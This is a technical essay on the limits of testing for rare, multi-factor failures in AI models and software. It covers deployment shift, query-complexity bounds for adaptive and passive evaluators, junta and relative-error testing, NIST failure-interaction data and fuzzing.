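Factors A and B occur together in 1 in 10,000 test inputs and 1 in 100 deployment inputs. A tester who draws 3,000 random test inputs has a 74% chance of never seeing them together. If every query passes, the 3/m rule gives an upper bound of 0.1%, which is correct for the test distribution. But the failure rate in deployment is 1%, ten times the bound. To detect the difference, the tester would have to compare how often A and B occur together, because each occurs in 1% of inputs in both distributions.

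Even a correlation of 0.1 between the factors would make them occur together about once in 900 inputs, eleven times as often as if they were independent. The gap widens as the number of interacting factors grows. If the email assistant's three factors always occurred together, they would do so once in 100 inputs instead of once in a million.

The two distributions in the table are close in total variation distance, a common measure equal to the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The distance here is about two percentage points, which is enough to multiply the rate of a rare failure by 100.

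A test result can support a claim about deployment if the tester knows how much the test and deployment input distributions differ. If no input is more than c times as common in deployment as in testing, the deployment failure rate is at most c times the test failure rate. After m random tests with no failures, the upper bound on the deployment failure rate is therefore 3c/m. In this example c is 100, so 3,000 passes show only that the deployment rate is below 10%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 300,000 random tests without a failure, or a test set in which the two factors occur together more often.

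Without any such link, as Kaur points out, passing the tests places no limit on the failure rate in deployment, because the failures could all come from inputs that almost never appear in testing but make up almost all of deployment. Kaur also compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers send.

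### Srivastava's bound for passive evaluators

Srivastava proves how large the resulting error must be for a passive evaluator, who draws m independent inputs from the test distribution. As in the bound for adaptive testers, the evaluator estimates the average deployment loss of either a safe model or an unsafe one, and L is the gap in expected loss between trigger inputs and all others. At most a share ε of test inputs are triggers, but at least a share δ of deployment inputs are. Whatever method the evaluator uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

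(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The last factor is the smallest possible chance that none of the m inputs is a trigger. When none is, the two models give the same answers, although their deployment losses differ by at least δL. Any single estimate is then wrong by at least δL/2 for one of them, and a coin toss between the models, as in the interval example, halves this to δL/4. (Adding the errors for both models, which always come to at least δL, would improve this to δL/2.)

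In the Portuguese example, ε is 0.0001 and δ is 0.01. L is 1 if a failure counts as a loss of 1 and a pass as 0. With 3,000 queries, the bound is then about 0.0019, while the quantity being estimated is either 0 or 0.01. For Srivastava's self-driving car, suppose that it snows in one test drive in 1,000 and in all of the owner's drives, and that the car always fails in snow. After 1,000 test drives, the error is still at least 0.09. The theorem covers only evaluators who don't choose their inputs, so it doesn't apply to one who suspects that snow is a problem and tests the car in it.

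Srivastava also calculates how many samples it takes to find a trigger. With ε = 0.001, the first one appears after 1,000 samples on average, and 2,996 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This is the 3/m rule solved for m. The paper's theorem states that ln(20)/ε samples (here rounded up to 2,996) are required, but its proof shows only that they are sufficient, because it replaces the chance of missing every trigger, (1 − ε)^m, with the slightly larger e^(−εm). The difference is trivial here, since the exact minimum is 2,995. For ε = 1/2, the formula gives six samples when five are enough. A tester who can choose the inputs may need far fewer.

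Finding a trigger is not enough to estimate the failure rate in deployment. The lower bound falls towards zero as m grows, but an evaluator who has seen failures on one test input in 1,000 still doesn't know whether they will occur on one deployment input in 1,000 or on all of them. That depends on δ, which the evaluator can't learn from the test answers.

### Testing for several distributions at once

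An evaluator who knows the deployment distributions can sometimes use one set of queries for many of them. Wu and colleagues call each distribution an environment. They ask how many queries it takes to estimate a model's expected loss in each of *r* environments with an error of at most *a*.

If the environments have nothing in common, the evaluator needs on the order of r/a² queries. The factor 1/a² arises because halving the random error of an average takes four times as many samples. In the proof, each environment contains a single input, on which the model fails with a probability slightly above or below one half. Answers on one input provide no information about the others, so the evaluator needs about 1/a² queries for each. Estimating only the loss in the worst environment takes just as many queries, since any environment could be the worst.

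When environments overlap, the evaluator can draw all the inputs from one sampling distribution q. To estimate the loss in an environment p, the evaluator multiplies the loss on each input z by p(z)/q(z), so inputs that are more common in p than in q count for more. The average of these weighted losses is correct in expectation, but a few very large weights can make it unreliable. The χ²-divergence, which is the average of (p(z)/q(z) − 1)² over inputs drawn from q, measures how much the weights vary. Wu and colleagues choose q to minimise the largest divergence across all the environments, and call this minimum the χ²-radius, V. The evaluator then needs on the order of (1 + V)·log(r/η)/a² queries, where η is the permitted probability of error.

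For example, suppose a model handles twenty topics and each customer uses ten of them equally often. There are 184,756 possible customers, each with a different set of ten topics. The evaluator samples all twenty topics equally. For any given customer, queries on that customer's topics get a weight of 2 and the rest get a weight of 0, so (p(z)/q(z) − 1)² is always 1, and so is the χ²-divergence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, shows that the evaluator can use about 12,700 queries to estimate every possible customer's failure rate, with 95% confidence that all the estimates are within five percentage points. With a separate sample for each customer, the evaluator would need about 584 million queries in total by the same inequality. Wu and colleagues use environments like these, each covering half of the inputs, to prove that the factor log(r) is unavoidable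 even when V is small.

They also show that the dependence on V is unavoidable for an evaluator who samples from a fixed q, provided no environment relies too heavily on inputs that q almost never produces. Whether this holds without that condition is an open problem.

A test can miss a rare failure even when the χ²-divergence is small. In the Portuguese example, the divergence of the deployment distribution from the test distribution is also exactly 1, although the failure rates differ by a factor of 100. The formula controls the error in percentage points, and an estimate that may be off by five points cannot distinguish a failure rate of 1% from zero. Designing the test around the suspected combination would be better. If the tester independently switches each factor on in half the tests, both are on in a quarter of them. A few dozen queries will then almost certainly reveal the failure.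 Giving each test with both factors on a weight of 0.01/0.25 = 0.04 yields the correct deployment failure rate of 1%.

A manageable number of queries is also enough for some infinite families of environments. Wu and colleagues consider n on/off factors that are each independently on with the same unknown probability. They show that on the order of √n·log(n/(aη))/a² queries are enough to estimate the expected loss for every value of that probability at once. For 100 factors, √n is 10. The result does not cover environments where the factors depend on each other, such as one where customers who write in Portuguese always attach a scanned form.

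## Proofs about when adaptive testing helps

Adaptive testing, which uses earlier answers to choose each new query, needs only hundreds of queries on some systems where random sampling needs thousands or millions. On other systems it saves none. The interaction order does not determine which systems benefit. Three systems illustrate this, and in each of them failure depends on 20 unknown factors out of 1,000.

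### Three systems with 20 interacting factors

In the first system, the failure is a conjunction. It occurs only when each of the 20 factors has its required value, and the tester knows neither the factors nor the values. If the tester knew that every required value was "on", a single query with all 1,000 factors on would trigger the failure. But if each required value is as likely to be off as on, every possible query has the same chance of triggering it, one in 1,048,576. The tester therefore needs at least 524,288 queries for an even chance of seeing the failure, however they choose them, and random queries take about a million on average. Adapting does not help find the first failure because, as with a single hidden failure, every earlier result is a pass, so the tester could have listed the same queries in advance.

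Adapting helps a great deal after the first failure, because the tester can then begin the halving search described earlier. The tester reverses the first 500 factors of the failing input. If the result still fails, none of the 20 is among those 500; if it passes, at least one is. Ten queries of this kind locate the first factor that matters. The tester leaves that factor unchanged and searches the later ones in the same way, so finding all 20 takes about 200 queries. The tester can read their required values from the failing input.

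*Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (2020) applies this method to software faults, under the name of group testing. It gives the number of tests as D log N for D causes among N candidates, and notes that checking candidates one at a time is better once D reaches N/log N, which is about 100 causes for 1,000 factors. With 20 causes, there is little room to improve on this method. There are about 3.4 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 factors out of 1,000, and each pass-or-fail answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so no method can guarantee success with fewer than 138 tests.

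Most of the saving comes from changing the plan once, after the tester finds a failing input. The tester can then make 600 copies of that input, reverse each factor in each copy with probability 1/20, and run all the copies at once. If a copy still fails, every factor reversed in it can be ruled out as irrelevant to the failure. About 1.8% of the copies rule out any given irrelevant factor, so 600 copies rule out all 980 of them with a probability of about 98%. Someone who can run a model many times in parallel might prefer one batch of 600 queries to 200 queries run one after another.

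A tester who never adapts can still find the relevant factors but needs more queries. Eighteen million random queries produce about 17 failures. Each of the 20 relevant factors has the same value in all 17, while an irrelevant factor has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of doing so. For this conjunction, adapting reduces the total from about 18 million queries to about one million, but cannot reduce it further.

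These searches assume that every hybrid of two inputs makes sense. Half of one email joined to half of another may be gibberish, and the model's reply may be neither a pass nor a failure. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes a search between a working and a failing run of a program, and it includes a third outcome, "unresolved", for such cases. Each unresolved test uses a query without halving the set of differences left to search.

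The second system has the same failure, but its output also shows how many of the 20 required values the input has. The tester can start from any input and change one factor at a time, keeping a change if the count goes up and undoing it if the count goes down. After at most 1,000 changes, the input has all 20 values and the system fails.

Researchers who study search algorithms use simplified versions of these two systems, in which every factor matters. The "needle" function is the single hidden failure discussed earlier. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) also gives random search without repetition as the best possible method for finding it. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) concludes that no hill climber or evolutionary algorithm can find the needle in less than exponential time. The "OneMax" function counts how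 many factors have the right value, and 21 queries are enough for 20 factors. According to *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (2015), the best methods need only on the order of n/log n queries for large n, because each count carries more information than a yes or no.

Much cruder feedback is also enough. Suppose the output shows only a faint warning sign, such as an odd turn of phrase, when at least 15 of the 20 values are right. About one random input in 48 has that many. The tester takes such an input and its exact opposite, which has at most five right values and so shows no sign. By repeatedly halving the set of factors on which the two inputs differ, the tester uses ten queries to find two inputs that differ in only one factor, one with 15 right values that shows the sign and one with 14 that doesn't. The tester then changes each factor of the second input on its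 own. The sign returns for the six factors whose values are wrong, and correcting all six together triggers the failure. The whole search takes about 1,060 queries instead of a million. Adaptive search on real models depends on whether their passing outputs contain hints like this.

The third system fails when an odd number of the 20 factors are on, so failure is a parity function. Half of all inputs fail, and random testing finds a failure after two queries on average. To identify the factors, the tester runs one input with everything off and 1,000 inputs with a single factor on each. The answer changes for exactly the 20 factors that matter. The tester can choose all 1,001 queries in advance. In principle, about 145 random queries would be enough, because each one rules out half of the wrong sets of factors, but checking 10^41 sets against the answers one by one would take impossibly long.

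| System (20 relevant factors out of 1,000) | Share of inputs that fail | Queries to see a failure | Queries to name the 20 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 1 million | about 200 more |
| Conjunction, with a count of right values | 1 in 1,048,576 | at most 1,001 | the same 1,001 |
| Parity | 1 in 2 | 2 | 1,001, fixed in advance |

All three systems have interaction order 20, but only the first is hard to test, because its failures are rare and its passing outputs don't indicate how close a query came to causing a failure.

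An adaptive tester's plan forms a tree that branches at every answer. With pass-or-fail answers, a plan of q queries contains fewer than 2^q different inputs, and a non-adaptive tester could run them all. Chen, De and colleagues (2025), in *Halfspaces are hard to test with relative error*, call this a standard fact. Adapting can therefore reduce the number of queries at most exponentially. If nearly every answer is a pass, the tester stays on one branch and gains nothing from the others.

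### Testing how many factors matter

The examples took it for granted that exactly 20 factors matter. Covering arrays, too, are only as good as the assumed limit on how many factors interact. A tester can check a related limit by junta testing, which decides whether a function depends on at most k factors or is ε-far from every function that does. A system that depends on at most k factors cannot have a trigger that needs more than k. (Xi Chen, a computer scientist at Columbia University, is a co-author of many of the results that follow.)

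Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Distribution-free Junta Testing*, describe a simple adaptive tester. It keeps a list, initially empty, of factors known to matter. In each round it draws a random input and reverses each unlisted factor with probability one half. If the answer changes, it uses a halving search to find one responsible factor and adds that factor to the list. It rejects the function as soon as the list contains more than k factors, and accepts it if this has not happened after 8(k+1)/ε rounds. It never rejects a k-junta, because for each listed factor it has found two inputs that differ only in that factor and get different answers.

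The tester also has to catch functions that are far from every k-junta. *Almost Optimal Distribution-free Junta Testing* (Bshouty, 2020) gives a short proof that each round has a good enough chance of finding a new factor. If the list contains at most k factors, fixing the values of all the others leaves a function that depends only on the listed ones. This function is a k-junta, so it disagrees with the original function on at least a share ε of inputs. That holds for any fixed values, so it also holds on average for random ones. Each round therefore finds a new factor with probability at least ε, and k+1 discoveries take about (k+1)/ε rounds on average.

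For 1,000 factors, k = 20 and ε = 0.01, the tester runs up to 16,800 rounds of two queries each, or 33,600 queries. The 21 halving searches add only about 210 more. Bshouty makes the number of queries independent of the total number of factors by dividing the factors at random into 2k² blocks, here 800, and treating each block as a single factor. The 20 relevant factors all land in different blocks with a probability of at least 76%, and a search over 800 blocks takes ten queries however many factors the system has.

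The table gives the best known results. O(...) means that this many queries are enough, and Ω(...) means that every tester needs at least this many, both up to a constant factor. Results marked "about" also leave out logarithmic factors. In the last two rows, an unknown distribution determines how much each input counts. The tester can draw random inputs from it, as an evaluator might draw from a log of real use, and can also query any other input.

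| Inputs | Tester | Queries that are enough | Queries that are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Adaptive | O(k log k + k/ε) | Ω(k log k) |
| Uniform | Non-adaptive | about k^(3/2)/ε | about k^(3/2)/ε |
| Unknown distribution | Adaptive | about k/ε | Ω(k log k) |
| Unknown distribution | Non-adaptive | O(2^k/ε) | Ω(2^(k/3)) |

For uniform inputs and very small ε, Bshouty and Haddad have since shown that O(k·2^k + 1/ε) queries are enough. With k = 5, the first term is 160, so when ε is below about 1/160, the number of queries grows only as 1/ε rather than k/ε.

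### Why adapting sometimes saves an exponential factor

With uniform inputs, adaptive testing reduces the number of queries by a factor of about √k, which is 10 for k = 100. A function that is ε-far from every k-junta differs from each of them on at least a fraction ε of all inputs, so the differences are spread widely. A non-adaptive tester can prepare pairs of random inputs that differ only in certain blocks of factors, and some pairs will reveal the differences wherever they are.

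*Settling the query complexity of non-adaptive junta testing* (Chen, Servedio and colleagues, 2017) proves the lower bound of k^(3/2)/ε using functions that make such planned comparisons less useful. In these functions, one large hidden group of factors determines which of many small random functions produces the answer. If two planned inputs differ in more than a few factors, they probably select different small functions, so comparing their answers gives little information about the factors.

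When the distribution is unknown, the differences can be concentrated where a non-adaptive tester will not recognise them. Chen, Liu and colleagues start with a random junta on k hidden factors. These factors divide the inputs into 2^k sections, and the junta gives a single answer throughout each section. They then pick somewhat more than 2^k inputs at random and restrict the distribution to those inputs. They also build a second function that is far from every k-junta. For each chosen input, they toss a coin and assign the result to that input and to every input in its section that differs from it in fewer than 40% of the factors.

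The tester can tell the two functions apart only by finding two inputs in the same section with different answers. With 2^(k/3) samples spread over 2^k sections, two samples will almost never fall in the same one. Modifying a sample does not help a tester who doesn't know the hidden factors, because a small change doesn't affect the answer and changing 40% of the factors almost certainly alters a hidden one, which moves the input to a different section.

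An adaptive tester can find the factors to hold fixed. It takes two samples with different answers and repeatedly halves the set of factors on which they differ until it finds one that matters, then repeats the search with other samples. After a few searches, it can hold the factors it has found fixed and reverse a random half of the rest. If the function is a junta and the tester has found every factor that matters, the answer never changes. With the second function, the answer changes about half the time, and each change starts a search for another factor, until the tester has found more than k.

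The same construction doesn't make testing difficult when the inputs are uniform. The regions around the chosen inputs make up a negligible share of all inputs, so the second function is almost identical to a k-junta and a tester may accept it. The function counts as far from a junta only under a distribution that puts all its weight on the centres of those regions. A deployment distribution can be similarly concentrated, for example when all of a company's prompts come from a few templates.

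The exponential gap matters only when k is fairly large. For k = 20, 2^(k/3) is about 100, which is no obstacle, while for k = 60 it is about a million. The proof also requires at least 200 factors in total for each relevant one, so at least 12,000 for k = 60.

### Systems that depend slightly on everything

The junta testers above count every factor that matters at all, so they would probably reject any neural network. A tolerant tester has to accept every function that is ε₁-close to some k-junta and reject every function that is ε₂-far from all of them, where ε₂ > ε₁. A single change in the answer no longer proves anything, so the tester has to estimate how far the function is from the nearest k-junta.

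Tolerant junta testing is much harder. For a constant gap between ε₁ and ε₂, non-adaptive testers need about 2^√k queries, and *Optimal Non-Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing via Local Estimators* (2024) shows that this many are enough, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. In *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions*, Chen, Patel and Servedio (2025) found an adaptive tester that needs only about 2^(k^(1/3)) queries, so adapting provably helps here too. These formulas describe growth for large k, and the logarithmic factors in the exponent are too large for them to give a useful number of queries for k = 20.

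Chen and Patel (2023) proved in *New Lower Bounds for Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing* that adaptive testers need at least k^Ω(log(1/(ε₂−ε₁))) queries when both distances, ε₁ and ε₂, lie between 0.01 and 0.49. If the gap between them is 1/k, the bound is k^Ω(log k), which grows faster than any polynomial in k. Their proof compares two functions of k + ℓ factors. In the first, a separate coin toss sets each answer. In the second, ℓ of the factors are hidden, and the other k divide the inputs into cells of 2^ℓ inputs each. Coin tosses again set the answers, except that every cell must have an odd number of failures. No cell can then split evenly between passes and failures, so the most common answer in a cell is right slightly more often than in the first function. This makes the second function slightly closer to a k-junta.

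Until the tester has tried every input in a cell, the answers in that cell look exactly like coin tosses. To complete a cell, the tester must query some input and also its copy with exactly the ℓ hidden factors reversed. With k = 100 and ℓ = 10, there are about 47 trillion possible hidden sets. Half a million queries contain only 125 billion pairs, so the chance that they include a suitable pair is below 0.3%. Adapting doesn't help, because the answers up to that point are all coin tosses and can't guide the choice of the next query. A parity of factors is easy to detect, as the third system showed, but here the parity is over the answers in a cell, so the tester can't detect it until the cell's last answer is in.

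The distinction in this example is very fine. Changing at most one answer in each cell of 1,024 turns the first function into one like the second, so their distances from the nearest k-junta differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing* (Tal and Yuan, 2026) reports that for coarse distinctions, such as ε₁ = 0.01 against ε₂ = 0.49, nobody has proved that the number of queries must grow faster than a polynomial in k, or found a tester that needs far fewer than 2^(k^(1/3)) queries. The paper does extend the k^Ω(log k) bound to a new case, in which the tester has to decide whether the best k factors have a correlation with the answers of at least 1/k or at most 1/(2k²). A quantum tester could do this with a polynomial number of queries, but only if the system under test also ran on a quantum computer.

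An evaluator can avoid most of this difficulty by asking a less precise question. Chen and Patel cite a tester that accepts functions (ε/16)-close to a k-junta and rejects those ε-far from every 4k-junta, using a number of queries polynomial in k and 1/ε. It can distinguish systems that are close to depending on at most 20 factors from those that are far from depending on at most 80. If the second limit is only slightly above the first, say 21 instead of 80, the number of queries again grows fast for small gaps.

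### Failures too rare to count

Testers that measure distance as a share of inputs can overlook rare failures. According to *Relative-error testing of conjunctions and decision lists*, every conjunction over uniform inputs is either ε-close to "never fails" or depends on at most log₂(1/ε) factors. A tester with ε = 0.01 must take into account a conjunction of six factors, which fails on 1.6% of inputs, but may treat a conjunction of seven, which fails on 0.8%, as a system that always passes. Detecting a conjunction of 20 factors requires ε below one in a million. Since testing takes at least on the order of 1/ε queries, that means at least on the order of a million queries, as with the first system.

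Relative-error testing, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by dividing the number of disagreements by the number of failing inputs. For example, dropping one condition from a conjunction of 20 factors doubles the number of failing inputs. The two functions disagree on fewer than one input in a million, but the relative distance between them is 1. Adding a 21st condition instead gives a relative distance of one half.

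A tester that can query any input and request random failing inputs can test for a conjunction with O(1/ε) queries and samples, without adapting. All failing inputs of a conjunction have the same values for the required factors. So if the tester takes three failing inputs and builds a new input where a factor is on only if it is on in an odd number of them, the new input must fail too. Some other functions also satisfy this check, such as one that fails whenever A and B are equal. The tester therefore makes a second check, which essentially mixes two failing inputs by taking each factor from one or the other. In this example, mixing an input that has both A and B on with one that has both off can produce an input with A on and B off. That input passes, so the function is not a conjunction.

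Decision lists, which are chains of rules of the form "if this factor is on, answer 1, otherwise go to the next rule", also take about 1/ε queries to test. For k-juntas, Chen and colleagues reduced the number of queries from about 2^k/ε to O((k/ε)·log(k/ε)). *DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2026) gives a tester for functions that indicate failure whenever at least one of s conjunctions holds. Such a function describes a system with s separate triggers of any length. The tester uses a number of queries polynomial in s and 1/ε, whereas earlier methods needed more queries as the number of factors grew.

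| Class of functions | Ordinary testing | Relative-error testing |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 1/ε | 1/ε |
| Decision lists | about 1/ε | about 1/ε |
| k-juntas | about k/ε | about k/ε |
| At least one of s conjunctions | about s/ε | polynomial in s and 1/ε |
| Halfspaces | polynomial in 1/ε | at least about log n |

Halfspaces, in the last row, are functions that fail when a weighted sum of the factors passes a threshold. Chen, De and colleagues prove that the number of tests needed for halfspaces must grow with the total number of factors n, even when failing inputs are available. Their proof uses functions that fail on every input close to a hidden centre, which a few random failing inputs are not enough to locate. The result matters more for theory than for practice, because the bound depends on log n, which is only about 10 for 1,000 factors, and the constants in the proof are small.

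### What a known incident is worth

An evaluator could obtain failing inputs from incident reports, user complaints or an earlier version of the model. Chen and colleagues' first paper on relative error provides a way to estimate how much these inputs help. If a share p of all inputs fail, a tester without failing inputs can replace a relative-error test at precision ε with an ordinary test at precision pε. For many ordinary tests, the number of queries is proportional to 1/ε, so this change multiplies it by 1/p. For a conjunction of 20 factors, 1/p is about a million.

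In the first system of this section, an evaluator who starts from a known incident can skip the million queries that precede the first failure and run only the 200 that identify the factors. At one cent per query, this cuts the cost from about $10,000 to $2. The evaluator must be able to reproduce the incident, which requires a record of every factor that matters, including tool permissions and earlier messages. If the log contains only the last prompt, the system may not fail when that prompt is replayed.

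Real incidents are also not random draws from all failing inputs. Seventeen random failures would identify the 20 factors without any further queries, but 17 complaints from one company's customers might all share a language, a document template and a time of day that have nothing to do with the failure. The halving search avoids this problem because it starts from a single incident of any kind and finds the relevant factors by changing them.

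Incidents also come mainly from the most common trigger. Suppose a system has one trigger of 10 factors and another, unrelated one of 20. With uniform inputs, only about one failure in 1,000 comes from the second trigger. A relative-error tester with ε = 0.01 may miss it, and an evaluator would need about 1,000 random incidents to see it once. If the developer repairs the first trigger, incidents become very rare, and finding the second takes about a million queries again.

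## Records of software failures: how many factors were involved

A covering array rules out failures only up to an assumed interaction order, and testers have no proof of what that order is for real systems. To find out, Richard Kuhn, a computer scientist at NIST, and several colleagues read recall notices and bug reports in studies between 1999 and 2004. They counted how many conditions had to hold for each failure to occur and found no failure that needed more than six.

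### What NIST counted

The earliest records were of medical devices. In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, Wallace and Kuhn examined 383 recalls made between 1983 and 1997 because of software faults in products such as insulin pumps, pacemakers and ultrasound scanners. None of these faults had killed or seriously injured anyone. The researchers had only the US regulator's descriptions of each problem and its cause, which let them identify the type of fault in 342 cases. Only 109 of those descriptions contained enough detail to count the conditions needed to trigger the failure. Three of the 109 failures needed more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four.

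Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, used the public bug databases of two open-source projects. They took 194 reports on the Mozilla web browser, all the entries marked as verified, fixed and critical, and 171 on the Apache web server. They judged the number of conditions from each report's description. For example, one report described a subscription window that stayed blank until the user typed a search term, and they counted this as one condition, opening the window.

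Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, added 329 error reports from a large scientific database that NASA was still developing. In their example of how they count conditions, a microwave oven that fails when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes has a failure with two conditions.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), NIST's guide to the subject, presents these results alongside later ones for network security software and for a module that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Researchers had planted the errors in the aircraft module. The guide also covers 3,045 denial-of-service flaws from a public database of security vulnerabilities. Such flaws let an attacker make a system unavailable. The table gives the share of failures that needed at most the stated number of factors.

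| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (109 recalls) | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Browser (194 reports) | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Server (171 reports) | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA database (329 reports) | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Network security software | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
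| Aircraft module (planted errors) | not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Denial-of-service flaws (3,045 reports) | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2016) report in *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* that one or two factors cause most software failures and that progressively fewer failures involve three or more, a pattern they call the interaction rule. They add that neither NIST nor anyone else had found a failure involving more than six factors. NIST's website *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, last updated in 2025, still gives six as the maximum, now across thousands of failure reports.

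The table supports the general rule better than it supports the exact limit. Failures with six factors appear in only two rows, where they make up 0.6% of the browser reports and 3.6% of the server reports, or about seven reports altogether. Nearly 80% of the reports whose numbers appear in the table are denial-of-service flaws, which almost always have a single cause.

The rows also differ. Testing all pairs would have caught 97% of the medical device failures but only about half of the planted errors in the aircraft module. Kuhn and Reilly cite a similar spread within one program, the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. Tests of all pairs detected 88% of its bugs in finding a correct plan and 50% of those in the interface to the planning engine.

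### How far to trust the counts

Bug reports are an unreliable way to count the factors involved in a failure, and Kuhn and Reilly list errors in both directions. People reporting server bugs often listed all their configuration settings, of which perhaps one or two mattered. This inflates the count, so some of the six-factor failures may have needed fewer. Someone reporting a browser bug might name one function as the trigger when that function sets several conditions of its own, which makes the count too low. In some server reports, people named only the web page that caused the fault, without explaining what about the page was responsible. Other reports could not be classified at all.

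Any such count can also be too low, because someone who reports a bug mentions what seemed unusual and leaves out whatever is the same for everyone. If the blank window appeared only in one version of the browser, on computers with a certain font installed, the report would still list only one condition as long as everyone who read it had that version and that font. The count therefore depends on which factors people thought of varying, just as f in the earlier sections depended on the tester's list.

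### From six factors to "effectively exhaustive"

NIST uses these records to decide how many factors a covering array should allow for, and describes tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive". In the NASA study, Kuhn and colleagues suggest allowing for one more factor than past failures have involved. For example, if failures in a type of application have never involved more than four factors, they suggest testing all combinations of five.

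Failure records contain only the failures that someone encountered. A failure that needs 20 particular on/off settings occurs on about one random input in a million, and a user who saw it might restart the program and never see it again. It would enter the browser study only if the user reported it and a developer fixed it, which usually means reproducing it first. Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures*, found that hard-to-reproduce bugs tend to involve more factors. Selecting only fixed bugs therefore probably excludes some of the failures that involve the most factors. Kuhn and Reilly acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the reports don't show how thoroughly anyone had tested the software and that people may have been finding the easier bugs.

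How much the records can hide depends on how common each condition is. The table assumes that the conditions are independent.

| Factors in the trigger | Each condition holds in half of inputs | In one in 10 | In one in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 6 | 1 in 64 | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10^20 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 10^40 |

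In the second column, a trigger of ten factors would come up constantly in a popular browser. Its absence from the records is evidence that such triggers are rare, at least for settings that are on about half the time. In the third column, a trigger of six factors is as rare as a trigger of 20 factors in the second. If most conditions in real software are like that, six may be about the most factors anyone could have observed in a failure. The records don't include how often each condition occurred, so we can't tell from them which column is closer to the truth.

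Two kinds of evidence avoid this problem. The researchers knew about every error planted in the aircraft module, so none could be missing from the record because it was rare. None needed more than five factors, although that partly reflects which errors people thought of planting. NIST also reports that in several studies, tests of four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found. This evidence is stronger, since exhaustive testing misses nothing among the inputs it covers. But exhaustive testing is possible only for small systems or short lists of values, where one would least expect a trigger of 20 factors.

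A single condition in a program can depend on many variables. In their 2010 guide, Kuhn and colleagues used data on five airborne systems to count the variables in 7,685 conditions that decide which way a program branches. About 74% of the conditions involved a single variable, but 19 conditions involved more than six, and the two longest had 15 and 19. A mistake in one of those could easily take more than six factors to trigger. Kuhn and colleagues also observe that most failures involve more factors than most single branches do. Nested branches could explain this, because a faulty line inside three simple conditions runs only when all three hold.

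The guide suggests that as testing and use remove the simple failures, the remaining ones may depend on more factors. The evidence is mixed. The failures in medical devices already on sale were simpler than those in the browser and server, which were still under development, and the NASA study found no clear difference between finished products and development projects. But the network security products, which were also in use, had the lowest share of single-factor failures of any system in the table.

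Even if six were the right limit, a tester would still have to group values before covering them. Kuhn and colleagues consider a device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values. Covering all combinations of any four inputs takes at least 10,000 tests, and in practice perhaps 20,000. For six inputs the minimum is a million. A tester who can run only 10,000 tests can cover six-way combinations only if each input has at most four values, since 5^6 is 15,625. Most real inputs have far more, so the tester divides them into classes and assumes that the software treats every value in a class alike. The NASA study therefore uses the term "pseudoexhaustive" for most real systems. It is fairly clear how to divide temperature readings into such classes, but much less clear how to do so for the sentences given to a language model.

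The same study excludes software whose behaviour depends on complex sequences of events. Kuhn and colleagues mention the Mars Pathfinder probe, whose critical processes locked up after a complex series of events. An ordinary covering array varies the settings of one test but not the events before it. NIST's guide has a separate kind of array for testing the order of events. The study's exclusion largely covers an AI agent that takes hundreds of actions in a row.

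NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* calls the data "certainly not conclusive", and Kuhn and colleagues write in the NASA study that nobody can know in advance how many factors will be needed to trigger every fault. NIST also qualifies "effectively exhaustive" with "within reason!" and says there is no guarantee of finding all defects. Covering combinations of up to six factors is worthwhile because it catches the kinds of failure people have reported, with modest effort, but a failure could still depend on 20 factors.

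### Rare bugs and the cost of finding them

Testing for longer can also reveal rare failures. Fuzzing automates this by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Google has run fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines since 2016 and found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser that way.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how the number of bugs found grows with the number of machines. Their data came from more than four years of computing time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. They simulated extra machines by rescaling time, so that six hours on one machine stood for 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that the machines share everything they find instantly and without overhead, so real results would be worse.

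Using 512 machines instead of one cut the time to expose the same vulnerabilities in a standard set of programs from five hours and 40 minutes to under a minute. But each additional new bug took a multiple of the machines needed for the one before. If a company multiplies its machines by 100 and finds five new critical bugs in a month, this pattern suggests that finding the next five in a month would take at least another hundredfold increase.

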